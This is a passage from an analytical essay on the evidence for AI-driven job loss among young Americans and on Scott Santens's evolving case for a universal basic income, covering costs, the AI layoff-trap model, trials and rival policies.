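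The most detailed evidence on actual jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026, revised in August). They used monthly ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. In 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale had also found no broad disruption.

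Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap. The fall among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it.

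Employers caused the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by firing more of them. In one of the two outcomes Santens describes for a call centre, the company likewise doesn't replace workers who leave. People can therefore lose opportunities to AI without anyone losing a job, so the effect is easy to miss in layoff figures.

Federal Reserve researchers have found similar results. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reported in November that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations took longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing jobs faster. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, also found larger falls in job finding among highly exposed workers, along with less switching between jobs. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young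 Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that employment fell with exposure only among younger workers, and that the effect on overall unemployment was slight.

### Where the studies conflict

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among graduates aged 22–25. They used a national household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, because unemployment peaks when a new class leaves college. The rate also didn't rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates and for young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate still hadn't risen significantly.

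Both results could be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager has left an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. The ADP figures suggest that such moves offset much of the job loss. The exposed occupations held about 57% of young workers, so an 11% fall there took about 6 points off young people's employment. The other occupations held the remaining 43% and grew by 10%, which added back about 4 points. Total employment fell by only about 2%, which would be hard to see in a survey.

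Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years. If hiring had been weakening since late 2022, their baseline already included some of the decline, and they were mostly testing for a sudden jump. The payroll data suggest that the gap widened slowly, from 15% to 19% in eleven months.

The ADP sample may exaggerate the problem. It includes few very small firms and has more exposed occupations than the country as a whole. For 2022 to 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers in the ADP data, but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources gave similar results in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differed most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its survey may explain part of the discrepancy,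 but the 19% figure still shouldn't be applied to all young Americans.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. If something else has hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may remove part of its real effect. Exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic and had fallen back to their old position by late 2022, but they kept falling for more than three years afterwards, which a return to normal wouldn't explain. Excluding technology firms and accounting for interest rates made little difference.

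Hiring has also slowed in occupations less exposed to AI. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, calculated that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the fall in job finding since mid-2023, and called AI exposure "important but not dominant". Outside the United States, the difference in employment growth between more and less exposed occupations can be tiny. Hernaes and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used records of all private-sector employment in Norway and found growth of 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed from October 2022 to February 2026.

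AI has probably made it harder for some young Americans to enter exposed occupations, though by less than 19% across the country. This is far less severe than the failure of the two remaining job "engines" in Santens's essay. But the payroll figures end in June 2026 and Fairlie and Wu's end in August, so neither covers the period since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

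## Separating income from work: the case for a basic income

Employment studies have found far less job loss than Santens expected, but only part of his case for a basic income depends on mass job loss.

### Four reasons

Santens gives four reasons for a basic income, mostly as questions, without separating them. Only the argument about consumers depends on heavy losses, because businesses keep their customers if people who lose their jobs soon find others at similar pay, but not if total pay collapses. Martin Ford, whom Mureithi cites, made the same argument in 2026.

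The argument that nobody should have to do a machine's job under threat of destitution applies even if only one such job exists. The people still doing such jobs tend to be those who cost less than the machine, because employers usually replace a worker when a machine is cheaper. Santens wrote in 2023 that people who lose better jobs compete for worse ones and bid down their own pay, which makes automation less attractive. If a basic income let them refuse that pay, employers would have more reason to automate.

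Santens also asks whether many jobs exist only because of the incomes they provide. If so, those jobs would continue after they were no longer needed, which is the opposite of mass job loss. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because a private employer gains nothing by paying people for useless work, and Santens gives no example of one that does.

Finally, people with a basic income could turn down bad pay and take risks such as starting a business. This benefit doesn't depend on AI or job loss. Santens seems to agree, since he told Wentz in 2025 that a basic income was something "we actually should have done decades ago, if not centuries ago".

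### How Santens changed the argument

In 2016 Santens thought it unwise to count on new jobs. By 2023 he expected them to keep appearing as long as people had money to spend, and he wrote that there is no "end of work". His example was the New Orleans jazz brunch, where restaurants hire live bands even though recorded music is much cheaper. He had proposed a basic income as an answer to a shortage of jobs, and he now also saw it as a way to create them.

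In 2025 Santens told Wentz that people should watch for rising inequality and stagnant wages as well as unemployment. In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, a reply to a critic at the Guardian, he described a basic income as a floor on which people build other income and rejected the idea that it should replace all pay. Santens (2026) added that employers can hold wages down just by being able to replace people.

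This version of the argument fits the employment figures much better, because workers can lose bargaining power while keeping their jobs. But Santens dates the split between wages and productivity to 1973, so AI can't have caused most of it.

Santens now also calls the basic income a dividend. Developers trained AI on everyone's writing, pictures and music, he argues, so everyone should get a share of the proceeds. This argument doesn't depend on job loss, but it doesn't determine how large the share should be. It also fits awkwardly with a national scheme, since people all over the world produced the training data and he would pay the dividend to Americans.

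In April 2026 Santens launched the AI Pledge for Humanity, whose signatories promise to put some of their AI-related earnings into basic income projects. In *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why*, he explained that he was tired of AI leaders who predict a basic income without paying for one. Action Network's *The AI Pledge for Humanity* lists Moshe Vardi, one of the four researchers in the 2016 essay, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the founding signatories, but no head of a leading AI company. Most of the founding signatories don't say how much they will give. By 22 November the petition had 1,099 signatures, according to Action Network, which is very few for a campaign aimed at some of the world's richest people.

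### Has income come loose from work?

The labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay, is the most direct test of Santens's later argument. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 63% in American businesses outside farming in 2000, about 57% in 2016 and about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. About two-thirds of the fall since 2000 came before Santens wrote his essay, so AI is at most a recent contributor. Economists also blame foreign competition and the growing market power of large firms.

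The link between work and income has therefore weakened in the economy as a whole, but much less for the typical household. The income that workers no longer receive goes mainly to owners of capital, and people who own little still live on their pay.

A smaller labour share need not make workers poorer. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, points out that labour income is the labour share multiplied by the size of the economy. If output per person would grow by 2% a year without AI but grows by 5% with it, the economy after ten years is about 34% larger than it would have been. The labour share could then fall from 60% to about 45% before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI.

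Anthropic's economists reached almost the same numbers in an extreme scenario for 2030, which Tabarrok discusses in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026). AI makes the economy 32.4% larger, and the labour share falls to 45.2%. If output without AI were 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, output with AI would be 132.4, with 59.8 going to workers and 72.6 to owners. Consumers as a group would still have their wages, which weakens the essay's argument about lost customers. But owners would receive the entire gain, an outcome Santens has warned about more recently. Some workers could also lose all their wages while others get large raises, even though total wages barely change.

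### What it would cost

Santens objects that critics often estimate the cost of a basic income by multiplying the payment by the population, which ignores the money people pay back in tax. In his 2023 example, a man called Jim earns $70,000, receives a basic income of $14,400 and pays $7,000 more in tax, so the net cost of including him is $7,400.

Santens doesn't give the rest of the tax schedule. An extra flat tax of 10% would produce Jim's bill, and with that tax four people could fund the scheme among themselves:

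| Earnings | Basic income | Extra tax | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $14,400 | $0 | +$14,400 |
| $70,000 | $14,400 | $7,000 | +$7,400 |
| $144,000 | $14,400 | $14,400 | $0 |
| $362,000 | $14,400 | $36,200 | −$21,800 |

The gross cost is $57,600, but only $21,800 of that, or 38%, moves from one person to another. Santens told Wentz that the net cost is roughly a third of the gross cost, depending on the details. He is right that the net figure is the better measure of redistribution, but it leaves out the cost to everyone in the table who works of keeping 10 cents less of each extra dollar.

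In his reply to Porter, Santens cites an estimate by Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach that paying $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child would have a net cost of only about 2% of GDP. Their scheme takes back 50 cents of each dollar earned until the payment is gone. A single adult would break even at $32,000, and Jim, if he lives alone, would gain nothing. The same scheme therefore can't provide both the low cost and the $7,400 for Jim.

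### When customers lose their wages

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) formalize the argument about consumers in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They ask why firms would keep replacing workers when they can all see that doing so loses them customers. They answer that a firm keeps the whole saving from a layoff but bears only a fraction of the lost spending.

In their model, *N* identical firms sell to the same customers. Each worker earns *w*, and AI can do the job for *c*. A worker who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the lost pay through a new job or transfers. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore reduces the industry's sales by λ(1 − η)*w*, and the firm responsible loses only 1/*N* of that.

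Take seven firms with 100 workers each, and scale one of the paper's own sets of values to a wage of $100,000:

1. AI does a job for $30,000, so the firm saves $70,000.

2. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay and is $70,000 poorer. Workers spend half their income in this industry, so its sales fall by $35,000.

3. The firm bears a seventh of that, or $5,000. It gains $65,000 from the layoff, while the seven firms together gain only $35,000.

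4. Each further job is harder to automate. The first costs about $1,000 to hand over to AI, the second about $2,000, and so on. A firm acting alone stops at 65 jobs, where the cost reaches $65,000. If the seven firms decided together, they would stop at 35.

| Jobs each firm automates | Extra profit per firm | Income of each firm's original workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10 million |
| 35 | $612,500 | $7.55 million |
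| 65 | $162,500 | $5.45 million |

Owners and workers are both worse off at 65 than at 35. But if one firm stopped automating at 35 while the others went on to 65, it would end up $287,500 worse off than if nobody had automated anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by automating more, no matter what its rivals do.

A basic income doesn't help in this model, because people receive it whether or not they have a job. It raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount, so a firm still gains $65,000 from the next layoff. It could make the problem worse by attracting new firms, since each would then bear a smaller fraction of the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job equal to the damage the firm does to its rivals. In the example, the tax is $30,000, which reduces the number of automated jobs to 35.

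Santens replied in June 2026 in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. He accepts the trap but says the conclusion about basic income is built into the model, because the model treats basic income as a constant. He thinks a basic income would raise η, because people could afford to retrain, wait for a better job or start a business. This is possible, but the prediction about behaviour needs evidence. According to the paper, its result should not be read as a judgment on every kind of basic income, and the abstract of the 20 November revision no longer lists basic income among the failed remedies.

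Santens's example suggests a better reply. While Jim works, the scheme leaves him $7,400 better off. When he loses his job, he stops paying the extra $7,000 in tax, so it leaves him $14,400 better off. The scheme therefore replaces a tenth of his lost $70,000, which is the kind of replacement that η measures. Raising η from 30% to 40% in the seven-firm example would cut the excess from 30 jobs per firm to about 26. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas miss this effect because they fund their basic income from general revenue rather than through a tax that falls when someone loses a wage. The effect is small, so they are right that a basic income wouldn't end the trap.

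The model describes a danger more than a present crisis. The distinctive sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement isn't yet large or fast enough to cause it. If displaced workers found equally good jobs, η would be 100% and the trap would disappear.

Santens has also changed his mind about the tax. In June he objected that "automation isn't pollution" and wanted robots to advance as fast as they safely could. By September, in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (2026), he supported the tax and compared the lost spending to pollution. His version lets firms avoid it by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. That might change how firms behave, but the tax would raise less money for a basic income as more firms shared their gains.

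### Votes and trials

The 2016 essay named four countries in the "beginning stages of possible implementation". None of them adopted a basic income:

- **Switzerland** voted on the idea in June 2016, three months after the essay. Campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult. Over three-quarters of voters said no, as City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse* recalls.

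- **Finland** paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and let them keep it if they found work. They worked about six days more in the second year than a comparison group, though a change in benefit rules during the trial makes that hard to interpret. They also reported more trust in other people and in institutions. The government did not continue the payments.

- **The Netherlands** let several cities relax the conditions on social assistance. Recipients had fewer duties to look for work or could keep more of their earnings, but nobody outside the welfare system got anything.

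- **Canada** had a trial in Ontario, which began in 2017 with about 4,000 people on low incomes. The payments shrank as people earned more. A new provincial government cancelled the trial the next year, before researchers could measure its full effects.

The largest American trial began in late 2020. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman backed with $14 million of his own money, randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. In 2024 Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported that the larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and labour force participation by two percentage points. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. They were more interested in starting a business, but the researchers found no clear rise in the number who did, and no improvement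 in the quality of recipients' jobs.

Santens described this to Wentz as a reduction in work of about 2%, or 15 minutes per workday. The 15 minutes is correct, but it is about 3% of an eight-hour day. The 2% probably comes from the separate figure for people leaving the labour force. Either way, the effect is much smaller than the title of AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026) suggests.

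The results on job quality fit Santens's argument less well, because he expects people with a basic income to hold out for better work. He could fairly answer that employers had no reason to improve their offers when only a tiny fraction of applicants could afford to refuse. Such trials can't show what would happen to wages, prices or taxes if everyone received the money permanently. The American Enterprise Institute reached a similar conclusion in its review of 122 trials, according to The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show*.

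Alaska comes closer to a real test because it has paid nearly all residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect on overall employment and an increase in part-time work. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and Alaskans don't pay for it through an income tax. A payment of $14,400 funded by higher taxes could have quite different effects.

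### Objections and rival policies

Many critics reject the premise that jobs are disappearing. ITIF's *UBI* (2026), a commentary from a technology policy think tank, notes that American job losses from downsizing and closures in early 2025 were at their lowest rate since records began in 1995. This is a good answer to the consumer argument for now, but it doesn't address the arguments about bad pay and inequality.

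Retraining, which Andrew Ng favours, does more than a basic income to fix the layoff trap, because it helps people recover their previous pay. But retraining works only if there are jobs to train for. Writing in The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar compares retraining alone during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons to the Titanic's passengers. He wants to fund public jobs with a tax on AI, raising the tax rate until new jobs keep pace with lost ones.

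Public jobs would also preserve the sense of purpose that Vardi worries about losing. Korinek (2022) replies that people could still work for structure and meaning if their income came from elsewhere, and suspects that society would eventually be better off finding other sources of structure and meaning. That seems plausible in the long run, but a 50-year-old who has just lost a career may reasonably prefer a job.

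Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, reports that he also wants tax incentives for employers to keep their staff. Wage insurance costs much less than a basic income because it goes only to people who have lost pay. But it doesn't help graduates who can't get a first job, because they have no old wage to insure, and slower hiring of young people is the clearest effect of AI on employment so far. According to Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Amodei would add a basic income, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains, if displacement turned out to be large and permanent. Santens thinks it unwise to wait until then.

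A country could also expand the benefits it already has. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that familiar programmes can deal with the inequality and insecurity AI might cause. At any given time, most Americans don't have a job, including children, retired people and full-time carers, and the state already supports many of them. Santens's best reply is that the existing programmes miss too many people. He says unemployment insurance reaches only about 30% of the unemployed and food stamps about two-thirds of people in poverty. But a government willing to pay for a basic income could close those gaps instead, probably for less.

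Knight reports that Altman no longer considers fixed cash payments enough on their own and wants citizens to hold a stake in AI's profits, for example through a public wealth fund. Such a fund would grow with those profits, but it could take decades to build, and its payments would shrink when profits fell.

Santens wants to combine the two ideas by making large companies issue new shares worth 1.5% of their stock to the public every year. According to his site's *AI dividend* page, this would raise more than $1.4 trillion a year, or about $365 a month for each American. That is less than a third of Jim's $1,200, and paying it would mean handing out the full value of the new shares each year. In his reply to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, however, Santens described a fund that would keep the shares and pay out only their dividends. If those dividends were 1.5% of the shares' value, the first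 year's payment would be about $5 a month.
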